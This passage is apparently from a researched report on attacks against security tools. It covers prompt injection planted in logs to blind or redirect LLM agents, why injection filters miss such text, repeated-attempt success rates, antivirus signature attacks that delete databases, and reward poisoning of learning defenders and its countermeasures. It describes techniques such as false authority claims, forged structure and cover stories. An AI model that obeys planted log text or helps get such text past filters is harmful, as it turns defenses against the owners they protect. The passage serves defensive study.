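The tests covered 48 combinations of attacker text, task and defense, with three tasks and four levels of defense. Direct overrides never got the model to label an attack benign, under any defense. Obfuscated text failed in all three tasks. When the model had only a basic prompt, false claims of authority suppressed detection of 68% of the attacks (about 82 of 120).

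The weaker texts, which failed, also serve as a rough control. The model never labeled an attack benign when the entry contained a direct override, so it presumably wasn't missing these attacks on its own.

Summaries were the most vulnerable. Forged structure succeeded in 96% of them under the basic prompt, but the model never used the label "benign". It left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. One summary described an obvious database attack as routine application traffic. Software that scanned the summaries for an explicit all-clear would have missed nearly all of these failures.

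This may be because a label requires a single judgment, while a summary also requires choosing which facts matter and how strongly to state them. Planted text can affect each of those choices.

### What simple defenses changed

Pandey and Bhujang compared the basic prompt with three defenses that a developer could add in an afternoon. "Marked fields" puts tags around each part of the log and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The keyword filter keeps the tags and adds a program that removes suspicious phrases before the model reads the log. "Fixed answers" uses the tags without the filter and forces the output into one of a few prepared forms.

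| Task and planted text | Basic prompt | Marked fields | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
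| Advice, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all four kinds of text and three tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The averages fall steadily from left to right, but they understate how often the more effective attacks work. Half of the results in each average come from direct overrides and obfuscation, which rarely worked even under the basic prompt. With only false authority and forged structure included, the averages are about 51%, 33%, 23% and 24%, so fixed answers do no better than the keyword filter. An attacker would also choose the most effective text, and for summaries that text still worked more than a third of the time under every defense.

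False authority changed labels 33% of the time with fixed answers, compared with 15% with marked fields alone. That gap is larger than the margin of error, which is roughly 7 to 9 percentage points for each rate. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has to choose from a short list, its deference to the supposed administrator tips more decisions toward "benign". They didn't test this explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that each extra defense helps.

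Commercial filters did worse in LogJack. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attack texts and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter didn't inspect what the agent's tools returned, so it couldn't catch any of the attacks.

All of these filters detected the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. Shah attributes the difference to the filters' training on blunt orders and to the log's timestamps, error codes and service names, which make a planted command look like routine operations. A customer who tests a filter by pasting in famous injection phrases will therefore get a misleadingly good result. When Shah reported the problem, Google replied that its reward program for security flaws did not cover bypassing its safety filters.

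Shah found that checking the agent's proposed commands worked somewhat better than checking its input, because dangerous commands are easier to recognize than disguised text. But checking commands can't help when the agent wrongly does nothing.

### Blinded agents and destructive ones

A planted command can do damage only if the agent has the power to carry it out, but planted text can make an agent miss an attack even if the agent can't take any action. GPT-4o-mini had no tools in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, yet it could still have kept a real attack from a person's attention.

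The harm from a blinded agent depends on what other monitoring the owner has. If analysts still read the original alerts, a false summary may only waste some time. If the agent's verdict closes the alert, the intruder may go unnoticed until another system raises the alarm. Blinding an agent is still a weaker form of goal inversion than making it attack its own network, because the blinded agent hasn't disconnected or deleted anything.

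The difference between the two failures is smaller when the attacker wants a false alarm. The attacks in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had four aims: causing false alarms, hiding activity, leaking information and taking over the model's output. If another program isolates whatever the model labels malicious, a false alarm is enough to take down a healthy server. The attacker doesn't have to plant a command, and telling the model not to make repairs wouldn't help.

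### Why other tests give such different rates

Karanjai and colleagues report a much higher success rate than most of the results above. They attacked three production models using a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the planted text across several entries, which gets it past filters that check one entry at a time, still worked 76.4% of the time. A combination of input filters, firmer prompts and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4%, though 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

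The way an analyst phrases a request can change the result as much as the choice of model. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) tested agents that investigate compromised computers by planting text meant to hide the intruder's traces. The 800 trials covered four models and four ways of asking for the same check. With the most formal request, which set out steps and required an answer in fixed fields, the attack worked 12% of the time against gpt-oss-120B and never against the other three models. With a more relaxed request, it worked in every trial against Qwen3-235B.

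This appears to contradict Pandey and Bhujang, who found that many attacks still succeeded with fixed answers. One possible reason is that Nakajima planted an instruction to reply with a particular sentence, and a form with fixed fields has no place for that sentence. An attacker who knew the form could try to influence the field for reporting whether anything is suspicious. Nakajima's formal request also required the model to list its reasons, which might have kept its attention on the evidence. The published rates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

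The amount of text around the attack also matters. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested log summaries on five small open models and counted an attack as successful when the summary passed on the attacker's contact details. Attacks succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs. When the system had ten logs to draw on and one contained planted text, the rate was 60.4%. With 50 logs it was zero, although the planted text reached the model every time. Pandey and Bhujang's model read one entry at a time, so their 96% figure is probably too high for a tool that summarizes hundreds of entries. It may be more realistic when an analyst has already narrowed an investigation to a few suspicious events.

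The logs were also cleaner than real ones. Pandey and Bhujang generated them from templates, while a real logging system may shorten long fields, rewrite characters or rearrange the contents. Any of these changes could stop a planted text from working, or occasionally help it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, addresses this problem by tracing which attacker-written fields survive logging in a production system and then reach an agent.

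LogJack used real cloud storage, but Shah wrote the planted texts by hand and didn't test any commercial debugging agent. Because the software intercepted the commands, the results show what the agents attempted. A production system might have refused some of those commands for lack of permission.

### Newer models and persistent attackers

Results like these go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator of a model's behavior based on earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of attacks under the basic prompt, but the actual figure was zero. Their own results could also go out of date, since they come from one small model that was already old in 2026.

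Broader tests, not specific to logs, suggest that recent models resist injected text better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran planted commands in more than half of its LogJack trials. The competition used a stricter test than LogJack, counting an attack as successful only if it also left no clue in the agent's final answer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models when the attack was hidden in material the agent processed. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of such attacks.

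A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% after about 24. Some situations therefore seem to resist repeated attacks, although most had given way by the 200th attempt.

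Tests that use hand-written attacks may also understate the danger. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) is the closest test of a current model on security logs. Canale simulated a large company's logs and had two Google models, a version of Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, decide which alerts to close. Fixed texts that resembled instructions rarely worked. Canale compared each case with and without the text and found that flash-lite closed one because of it and Gemini 4 closed none. With the text present, Gemini 4 sometimes rated the case as more serious.

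Canale then used another model as an attacker that could learn from failed attempts. It wrote a text, saw only the verdict and tried again. Against flash-lite, the attacker succeeded in 6 of 27 cases on the first attempt and in 15 within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 4 of 24 cases on the first attempt and in no others after three more attempts. Some of those four successes may have been luck, because Gemini 4 doesn't always give the same verdict on the same alert.

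The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was approved maintenance. This fits the results for false authority in the older model and for false explanations in AIOps agents. Telling a model to treat log fields as data doesn't protect it from false claims in that data.

A real attacker would find this harder, since outsiders can't normally see whether a defender has closed an alert. More than 80% of failed attempts also led the model to call the case malicious, so an attacker who keeps trying may draw attention to the intrusion.

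Even without planted text in the logs, Flash-lite, the weaker model, closed 19 of the 46 attack cases that Canale selected for this test, and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28.

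## Have deployed security products been turned on what they protect?

Researchers have many times turned deployed security products against what they protect, though these products were far simpler than AI agents. Since at least 2006, researchers have made automatic defenses block innocent users or delete their owners' files, often by sending a short piece of text. Confirmed cases of criminals doing the same are much harder to find.

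### Filters that learned to block good traffic

Worms are malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. They can spread faster than people can write signatures, the patterns a filter uses to recognize an attack, so researchers built systems that write signatures automatically. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could manipulate such a system into cutting off the network it was protecting.

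Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, found a way to do this without any wrong labels in the training data. They studied Polygraph, a research system that compares worm samples with harmless traffic. One version looks for short strings of bytes, called features, that are more common in the worm samples. A feature's score is the share of worm samples that contain it divided by the share of harmless samples that contain it. Polygraph multiplies the scores of the features in a new message and blocks the message if the result is above a threshold.

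Suppose that 5% of a website's traffic consists of one kind of legitimate request, and that those requests share ten features that appear nowhere else. The attacker adds three of the ten, chosen at random, to each copy of the worm. Each feature now appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of harmless ones, so its score is 6. If the worm's own features have a combined score of 10,000, the totals are:

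- 6³ × 10,000, or about 2 million, for a copy of the worm
- 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, for a legitimate request with all ten features

The legitimate request now scores higher than the worm, so any threshold low enough to catch the worm will also block every request of that kind. Newsome and colleagues expected most sites to let the worm through instead, which also suits the attacker. They noted that an attacker could choose the features to block a particular type of traffic.

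The attacker can't see the harmless training data and has to guess which features will work, though knowing the network protocol helps. Automatic signature generators also weren't widely used at the time, so this was an early warning. Even so, it is the closest of these precedents to reward poisoning, because the system learned a bad rule from data that the attacker had designed.

### Banning an address of the attacker's choice

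Tools that ban suspicious visitors were already running on thousands of servers. One of them, DenyHosts, had more than 6,000 users according to its website. It read the log of SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely, and banned any address with too many failed logins.

In *Log injection* (2007), Daniel Cid got DenyHosts to ban an address that had done nothing. Cid connected to an SSH server and, in place of a version number, sent text that imitated an SSH error message and named someone else's address. SSH correctly logged the text as a bad version number from Cid's address. But DenyHosts searched for the wording of the error anywhere in the line, so after five repeats it banned the address in the fake message. When Cid replaced that address with the word "all", DenyHosts locked everyone out.

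Two similar tools, BlockHosts and Fail2ban, had the same weakness, and their developers patched it. DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published, although adding one character to its search pattern was enough to stop this attack.

Tavis Ormandy (2007), replying on a security mailing list, thought that patching would not fix the underlying problem. Ormandy had reported similar flaws the year before and considered these tools "fundamentally flawed" because they let a privileged program act on text that strangers can write. Ormandy advised choosing strong passwords and ignoring the failed logins.

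A later flaw in Fail2ban supports this view. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, warned that versions before 0.8.11 could ban arbitrary IP addresses after reading a specially written email address. The flaw has a 2013 catalog number, so six years after Cid's article, the same kind of mistake had turned up in Fail2ban's code for reading mail logs. A language model that reads logs has a broader version of this problem because an attacker doesn't have to match an exact pattern.

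### Deleting a database by signing up for an account

Antivirus software can do more damage than a banning tool because it has permission to remove almost any file. Many products recognize malware partly by byte signatures, short sequences that occur in known malicious files. Someone who knows a signature can put it in a harmless file and wait for the scanner to find it.

In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016) tried to turn the open-source scanner ClamAV and several commercial products against what they protect. To work out the signatures, they changed known malware piece by piece and checked whether the scanner still recognized it. On average, 38% of the signatures they derived consisted of simple byte patterns.

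Wressnegger and colleagues showed how to use malware signatures remotely. An attacker who had been guessing passwords could finish by entering a signature as a username. The server would write it to the login log, and ClamAV would then remove the log, which held the evidence of the guessing. A single email containing a signature could make a commercial scanner quarantine or delete a user's whole inbox. These attacks need a scanner that acts on detected files automatically, which the researchers found was the default in several products.

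*EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (Bar and Cohen, 2023) took the idea much further. Bar and Cohen work at SafeBreach, which sells simulated attacks for testing defenses. They started with Microsoft Defender because Windows includes it by default. *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (Bar and Cohen, 2024) gives more detail on the method and on what happened after they reported it.

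The researchers downloaded about 3,600 malicious files and wrote a program that reduced each one to the part Defender needed to recognize it. This produced 130 signatures. They chose one that was 15 characters long, which Defender rated "severe", automatically quarantining the file that contained it. In files that aren't programs, Defender scanned the beginning and the end but skipped the middle. This didn't protect logs, because new entries are added at the end.

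The remaining problem was to get the signature into a file on someone else's machine. Ordinary software turned out to do this for anyone who asked:

| What the attacker does | Where the signature ends up | What the security product deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a request to a website | The web server's log | The log |
| Registers an account with the signature as the username | The website's database | The whole database |
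| Fails to log in over Windows file sharing, using the signature as the username | The Windows security log | The log |
| Sends an email with the signature in the subject line | The recipient's Thunderbird mailbox | The local mailbox |
| Gets someone to visit a malicious website | The browser's own database | The Chrome history and other saved data |

None of these attacks requires a password. The database attack worked on MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MongoDB, and the same signature triggered Defender on Windows and Kaspersky's endpoint product on Linux. Bar and Cohen also got Defender to delete the configuration file that a VMware virtual machine needs to start, and Defender's own record of what it had detected.

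Calling all of this "deletion" may overstate the permanent loss, because a quarantined file usually still exists and an administrator may be able to restore it. But a website is offline while its database is missing, and Microsoft later acknowledged that the technique could cause data loss.

Other products were harder to use this way. Avast and AVG scanned only files with certain extensions, and Trend Micro's product reacted only if the signature was at the very start of a file. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR were unaffected. Bar and Cohen attribute this to the products' use of machine learning instead of byte signatures. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* (2024) says that Cortex XDR also seemed susceptible to manipulation, but SafeBreach's own results for this attack don't support that.

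### Two patches and an unfinished repair

SafeBreach first reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2023. Microsoft released two fixes, one for CVE-2023-24860 and one for CVE-2023-36010. It rated both flaws 7.5 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could exploit them over a network without an account or any action by the victim.

| Date | What Microsoft did | What still worked, according to Bar and Cohen |
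|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Fixed CVE-2023-24860 | Deleting the logs of several web and file servers, and MySQL databases in an older format called MyISAM |
| December 2023 | Fixed CVE-2023-36010 | Deleting those logs, and MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB databases |
| Early 2024 | Replied that its current approach was a good balance | The same attacks, with no further fix announced |

In August 2023, Bar and Cohen said that the April patch had stopped remote deletion of databases, except those in the MyISAM format, which they reported that month. But by early 2024 they listed the other databases as vulnerable again. Either the April patch was less complete than it first seemed, or a later change to Defender undid part of it.

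The December patch shows why this is hard to repair. To stop the false alarms, Microsoft made Defender ignore MyISAM files, which it identified by their first byte and their record length of 256 bytes. When Bar and Cohen used longer records, Defender deleted the database again. They also modified a known malicious script to meet the same two criteria, and Defender ignored it, so the patch had given malware a way to avoid detection.

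In its final reply, Microsoft said it had improved Defender's detection, its response to detections and its built-in exclusions. It also said that customers could turn off automatic actions, and that the current approach "strikes a good balance between mitigating the risks" and providing what users expect. Some databases remain at risk, but Microsoft has a point, because attackers would store malware in databases and logs if Defender never touched them.

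Kaspersky told SafeBreach that the behavior couldn't be classified as a security vulnerability, though it planned some improvements. Techzine reports that Kaspersky later released a patch, but according to Bar and Cohen's slides from the same month, Kaspersky had not released a fix.

Nobody seems to have published a full retest since that April 2024 talk, so it is unclear which of these attacks still work. Microsoft (2023) says it typically updates Defender's malware definitions three times a day and its scanning engine once a month. The 15-character signature may well have stopped working, but an attacker could use the same method to look for another. SafeBreach has published its tools, so owners can check their own systems.

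### Deleting the wrong file

The SafeBreach work grew out of *Aikido*, an attack that a colleague, Or Yair, had presented the year before (Yair, 2022). Yair gave the security product a file that it was right to delete, then changed where the file's path led before the deletion took place. The attack didn't try to make a harmless file look malicious.

The attack starts with a harmless test file that scanners treat as malware, in a folder that imitates the location of an important system file. The attacker keeps the file open, so the product has to postpone deleting it until the computer restarts. Before the restart, the attacker replaces the folder with a link, so the same path leads to the real system file. The product then deletes that file instead.

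This required only an ordinary user account, and the damage could leave the computer unable to start. Six of the 11 products that Yair tested were vulnerable: Defender, Defender for Endpoint, SentinelOne, Trend Micro Apex One, Avast and AVG. eSecurity Planet reported that the other five came from Palo Alto Networks, Cylance, CrowdStrike, McAfee and Bitdefender. Yair suspected that some of these would also fail if someone found a way to make them postpone a deletion. Microsoft, Trend Micro and the maker of Avast and AVG released fixes, but SentinelOne had not yet named a fixed version when Yair presented the work.

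This attack is less alarming than deleting a database through a sign-up form, because the attacker must be able to run code on the machine. But SentinelOne's product was vulnerable to it, even though the planted signatures didn't affect that product. Better detection doesn't help if a product correctly identifies a threat and then deletes the wrong thing.

### How close is this to goal inversion?

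Defender correctly detected that the database contained 15 characters from a malicious file, but wrongly treated them as proof that the database was malicious. By following its rule, it removed the owner's working database. In that sense these attacks are goal inversion, and they closely resemble the attack on AIOps agents, where the log accurately recorded a false statement.

These cases are not reward poisoning. Defender had no reward for an attacker to change, and deleting one database didn't make it more likely to delete the next. DenyHosts didn't learn anything either. Only the signature generators learned from the attacker's data, and they learned from labeled examples rather than rewards.

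This difference affects repairs. The developer of a banning tool can fix one search pattern and send the fix to every user. A neural-network policy has no single pattern to fix, so the owner has to find the bad training data, retrain, and check that the new policy is better. Microsoft needed two attempts to fix Defender and still left gaps, even though its engineers could read the rules they were changing.

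Fixed rules also make the attack more reliable. The same 15 characters should work on every computer with the same version of Defender and the same settings, whereas a false story given to a language model may work in one run and fail in the next. An attacker who wants to damage thousands of companies at once might therefore prefer to target a product with fixed rules.

Better judgment will defeat many crude tricks, but strangers will still write part of the evidence that agents rely on. Unlike a byte signature, a language model can take context into account, so it could recognize that a file with ten years of customer records and one strange username is probably not malware. The products with machine learning did resist SafeBreach's signatures. However, the AIOps agents also had context, and they used it to add convincing details to the attacker's false diagnosis.

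### Attacks outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the rewards of a deployed defensive agent. There also seems to be no confirmed incident from 2025 or 2026 in which criminals used false evidence or instructions to turn an AI-based defensive agent against its owner. The nearest examples are researchers' demonstrations, such as Enriquez's test of Defender.

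The record for older products is nearly as thin. Microsoft listed neither of the two Defender flaws as exploited when it published the fixes. It rated exploitation "less likely" for the April 2023 flaw and "more likely" for the December 2023 flaw, by which time SafeBreach's tools were public. Those assessments date from the day of each fix, so they can't rule out later attacks.

The most serious claim of real-world abuse comes from two former Kaspersky employees, who alleged that the company tricked rival antivirus products into deleting legitimate files. According to Schneier's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, they said engineers added malicious code to common software files and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that shares samples among security companies. Rival products would then learn to flag the altered file, and would delete the genuine file from customers' computers if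 it looked similar enough. Batchelder and Jia (2013) had raised a similar possibility before the allegations, in a talk on the automation behind antivirus products. They asked what would happen if the data itself was the attack, for instance if malware samples didn't come from real infections.

Kaspersky denied the allegation, and the accounts of two former employees aren't enough to prove it. If true, it would be the best example of someone deliberately corrupting what deployed defenders learn in order to make them destructive, although it would involve false samples rather than false rewards.

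The lack of confirmed reward poisoning is only weak evidence that the attack is difficult, because learning defenders mostly train in simulators and criminals may have had hardly any suitable targets. Products that could act on planted false evidence, by contrast, are widely used. If planting it is as easy as the demonstrations suggest, one might expect to have heard of more victims by now. One possible reason is that criminals have easier ways to make money, since deleting a database is less profitable than encrypting it and demanding a ransom.

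Victims might also fail to recognize what happened. Security products often make mistakes without being manipulated, as the false alerts on the Swedish practice network showed. A company that found a healthy server disconnected would probably blame the product and adjust a setting. Several of SafeBreach's attacks deleted the log that an investigator would have wanted to read. Proving that someone had poisoned an agent's rewards would be harder still, because the investigator would need a trustworthy copy of the original rewards to compare with the altered ones.

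## Which reward designs are harder to corrupt?

The best protection for a learning agent's rewards is to base them on evidence that the attacker can't create or change. Better learning algorithms also help, but their guarantees hold only if the attacker behaves as the designers assumed or the corruption stays below a certain limit. These measures protect what the agent learns, but they don't stop an attacker from later fooling a well-trained agent with false observations.

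### Working backward from the poisoned rewards

An ordinary learner that sees only poisoned rewards adopts the attacker's policy. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) shows that an agent can do better if the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible. The attacker knows the environment and the true rewards, and makes the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that lets its target policy beat every alternative by a chosen margin. The agent knows how its actions affect the environment and how the attacker minimizes the change, but it doesn't know the true rewards.

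The simplest example has one situation and seven actions. The attacker wants the agent to choose action 4 and uses a margin of 1. The attack changes only three rewards, and the other four actions all earn less than 7.

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 (the attacker's choice) | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |

The agent sees only the last column. It reasons as follows:

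1. Action 4 looks best, so if someone poisoned the rewards, action 4 is the target.
2. Actions 1 and 7 trail it by exactly 1. An economical attacker pushes a rival down only as far as the margin requires, so these are the rivals that the attacker may have touched. Actions further behind needed no change, so their rewards are genuine.
3. The true reward for action 1 could be 7 + x, and for action 7 it could be 7 + y, where x and y are zero or more. The true reward for action 4 must then be 8 − x − y, because the cheapest attack raises the target by the same total amount that it lowers the rivals.
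4. If the agent chose action 4 more often than action 1, a large enough x would make its true average reward as bad as one likes. The same goes for action 7 and y. The agent therefore must not choose action 4 more often than either rival. Within that limit it wants action 4 as often as possible, since 8 is more than 7, so it chooses each of the three actions a third of the time.

The true average is then 22/3, or about 7.3, compared with 3 for an agent without this protection and 10 for one that knows the true rewards. In longer tasks, the agent applies the same reasoning to policies that differ from the target in a single action. The agent can calculate the resulting policy's score under the poisoned rewards, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that the policy's true score is at least as high. In a test with four situations, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the protected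 agent scored 0.03, and the best possible score was 0.34.

The guarantee fails if the attacker changes the rewards more than necessary. Suppose the attacker lowers action 1's reward to 6 instead of 7. Only action 7 now trails action 4 by exactly 1, so the agent splits its choices between actions 4 and 7. It calculates that its average reward must be at least 7.5, but the true average is 6. An attacker who knew about the method would probably make this slightly larger change.

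The designers must also guess the largest margin an attacker might use. If the guess is too low, the agent adopts the attacker's policy, as it would with no protection. If the guess is too high, the agent may hedge when nobody has attacked. For example, if the genuine rewards for the two best actions were 10 and 9, it would split its choices evenly between them and lose half a point on average.

Guarantees also depend on how the attacker measures the size of its changes. If the attacker minimizes the largest single change, no guarantee is possible in some cases. If the agent knows only that the measure belongs to a broad family that excludes this one, a guarantee is still possible, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

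Step 2 relies on exact ties, and random noise added after the attack makes them inexact. In tests with such noise, the protected agent still beat the unprotected one, but by less. The worst-case computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of situations times the number of actions. The larger test had 18 situations and four actions, whereas the 52-bit observation in CAGE 2 can distinguish about 4.5 quadrillion situations. An earlier version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), leaves extending the method to large problems for future work. It also proves that in some environments, the protected agent can do worse than the attacker's own policy for some possible true rewards.

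### An attacker who adjusts

An attacker who can try again can easily exploit a fixed guess about the margin. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) describes a defense in which the agent adjusts its guess too. In each round, the environment sets new true rewards, the attacker poisons them using some margin, and the agent picks a margin to assume and works backward as before. The agent then learns its policy's true score, and over many rounds it comes to favor the guesses that led to high scores.

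This attacker has an unlimited budget and can see the agent's policy and how the agent chooses its guesses. Even so, the agent's total shortfall, compared with always using the best single guess, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per round is therefore a tenth as large, ignoring constants. The agent may still fall well short of the ideal policy, because even the best guess doesn't fully undo the attack.

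Nika and colleagues tested this in a small navigation task with nine situations. Losses kept growing over 10,000 rounds for agents with no protection or with a guess fixed at 0.5, while the adjusting agent's losses leveled off. But the agent has to know the general form of the attack. The researchers prove that if the attacker can switch between two forms and the agent doesn't know which one is in use, the agent's losses can keep growing at a steady rate.

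The agent also needs a true score after every round, which is hard to get in network defense. A company that had such a score could ignore the poisoned rewards and learn from the score alone. Nika and colleagues reply that this is much slower, because their agent compares 20 guesses while an agent using only the scores compares 512 policies. They have a fair point about speed, but the harder problem in security is getting a true score that an intruder can't falsify.

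### Learners that tolerate some corruption

Another family of methods does not try to infer the attacker's goal. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) assume that the attacker gains control of each reward with a fixed probability ε, below one half, and can then replace it with any number.

Their version of Q-learning keeps the history of rewards for each action in each situation. It uses half of that history to set upper and lower cutoffs, then averages the values in the other half that lie between them. If the result still falls outside a plausible range, the algorithm uses zero instead. With enough data, the remaining error in the Q-values is at most proportional to

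σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)).

Here σ measures how much genuine rewards vary, γ is the discount factor, and λ is how often the rarest combination of situation and action occurs. The size of the false rewards doesn't appear in the formula, so replacing a reward with −10 million does no more harm than replacing it with −10. The error grows with the square root of the corruption, so cutting the corruption to a quarter only halves the error. Maity and Mitra also prove that no learner can avoid an error proportional to σ√ε/(1 − γ).

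If genuine rewards don't vary, the median recovers them exactly. In the infected-host example, replacing about 13% of the isolation rewards with −10 was enough to mislead an agent that used ordinary averages. An agent that used the median would still get the right value, +0.8, even if the attacker replaced 49% of them.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rewards the attacker corrupts are selected at random. If isolation accounts for one in twenty records, an attacker who could choose which rewards to corrupt would need slightly over half of those records, or about 2.5% of the total, to control the median reward for that action. The λ in the formula reflects a milder version of this problem, since the guarantee is weakest for rarely tried actions.

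Other work instead assumes a limit on the total change to all the rewards, written C. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) summarizes this work for tasks made up of separate, one-off decisions. Lykouris and colleagues (2018) guaranteed a limit on an agent's losses that multiplies C by the difficulty of the task. Gupta and colleagues (2019) improved the limit by adding the two instead. With ten actions, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and C equal to 50, the formulas give about 45,000 and 590, ignoring constants and logarithms.

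That is a large improvement, but the losses still grow with C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies decisions whose rewards depend on d features, with an attacker who can see each choice before altering its reward. The guaranteed limit on losses includes a term that grows with d times C, and an earlier proof shows that no algorithm can avoid such a term. If an attacker could shift every reward by 0.1 indefinitely, C would keep growing and the guarantee would soon be worthless.

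A company can limit how many training records any one machine supplies, or how much weight those records get. An intruder who controlled a few machines would then control only a limited share of the training data, which is closer to what these proofs require.

### Filtering strange rewards

A much simpler method is to throw away rewards that look abnormal. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) tests this on a simulated wireless network. The agent controlled a transmitter and a reflecting panel that steers radio signals toward receivers. Its reward was the total data rate, minus a penalty if the panel amplified signals without enough stored energy.

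The attacker knew the environment and the learning algorithm, and interfered only when the agent was doing well. It either flipped the sign of the reward or shrank the reward by multiplying it by a number below 1. In one comparison, shrinking the rewards did more damage than flipping them, because it kept the agent from reinforcing good actions.

The countermeasure first clips each reward to between −2 and 2, then discards any reward more than a set number of standard deviations from the recent average. Tashman and Cherkaoui report that this kept the data rate higher and steadier under the sign-flipping attack, and that a limit of one standard deviation worked better than two. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, but they show this result only as a graph. The countermeasure needs very little computation, and they contrast it with more rigorous methods that they consider computationally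 demanding and hard to integrate.

They suggest that the filter can handle many other manipulations, but they show it working only against flipped rewards, which are the easy case. Suppose recent rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the filter accepts anything within two standard deviations, or from 0.9 to 2.1. A flipped reward of −1.5 is far outside this range, but a reward of 1.5 shrunk by 30% becomes 1.05 and passes. The filter then includes that value in its running average, so repeated tampering could gradually lower the range it accepts. The filter also needs some untampered rewards to start from, and in these experiments it had ten.

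A worse problem for a network defender is that the filter can discard real rewards. The larger defender that Han and colleagues trained earned rewards close to 1 when things went well and −1 when a critical server was compromised. If its usual rewards were around 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the filter would discard the −1 as an error, and the defender would never learn from the event that matters most. The filter's success on a wireless network, where the data rate changes fairly smoothly, doesn't carry over to rewards that drop sharply in rare but real disasters.

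Clipping alone doesn't have this problem if the limits include the worst genuine outcome. It blocks huge false rewards but not sign flips. The environments with bounded rewards that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues rate as robust may also be less safe than they seem, because an attacker who would accept any of several similar policies has more chances to find a weak point. The researchers add a version of their test for this case.

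### Evidence the attacker cannot write

These limits matter less if some of the evidence behind a reward comes from sources the attacker cannot reach. In the corrupted reward channel problem, an agent could recover the true rewards only by checking them from trustworthy viewpoints.

Extra sensors provide independent checks on the reward only if they fail separately. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each sensor, independently of the others, and the reward follows the majority. If there is also a 5% chance that one intrusion takes over the system that collects all the readings, the attacker's chance of corrupting the reward stays at least 5%, however many sensors are added.

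| Number of sensors | Chance of a false majority, separate compromises only | With the shared route as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |

In the middle column, a false majority is over 100 times less likely with nine sensors than with one. In the last column, the risk can never fall below 5%, however many sensors the owner buys. The median in Maity and Mitra's method has the same weakness, because it works only while most readings are clean.

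A company could have an antivirus program, a login monitor and a file monitor on the same server, all reporting through one administrator account. An intruder with that account can alter all three reports, so they aren't independent sources. A traffic record from a separately managed network device would add more protection, as would a test from outside the company that checks whether the website still works. These have different owners and credentials, so the intruder would have to break in again to tamper with them.

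Rewards are harder to corrupt when the evidence for each outcome comes from a source that can observe it. An outside test can show that isolating a server took a service offline, even if every machine inside the network reports otherwise, but it can't show whether the server was infected. An investigator might have to examine a copy of the disk to determine that before the agent is rewarded. Such evidence is slow and expensive to collect, so the agent would get far fewer rewards. An attacker can also mislead everyone by causing real events, such as a burst of traffic that slows the website down.

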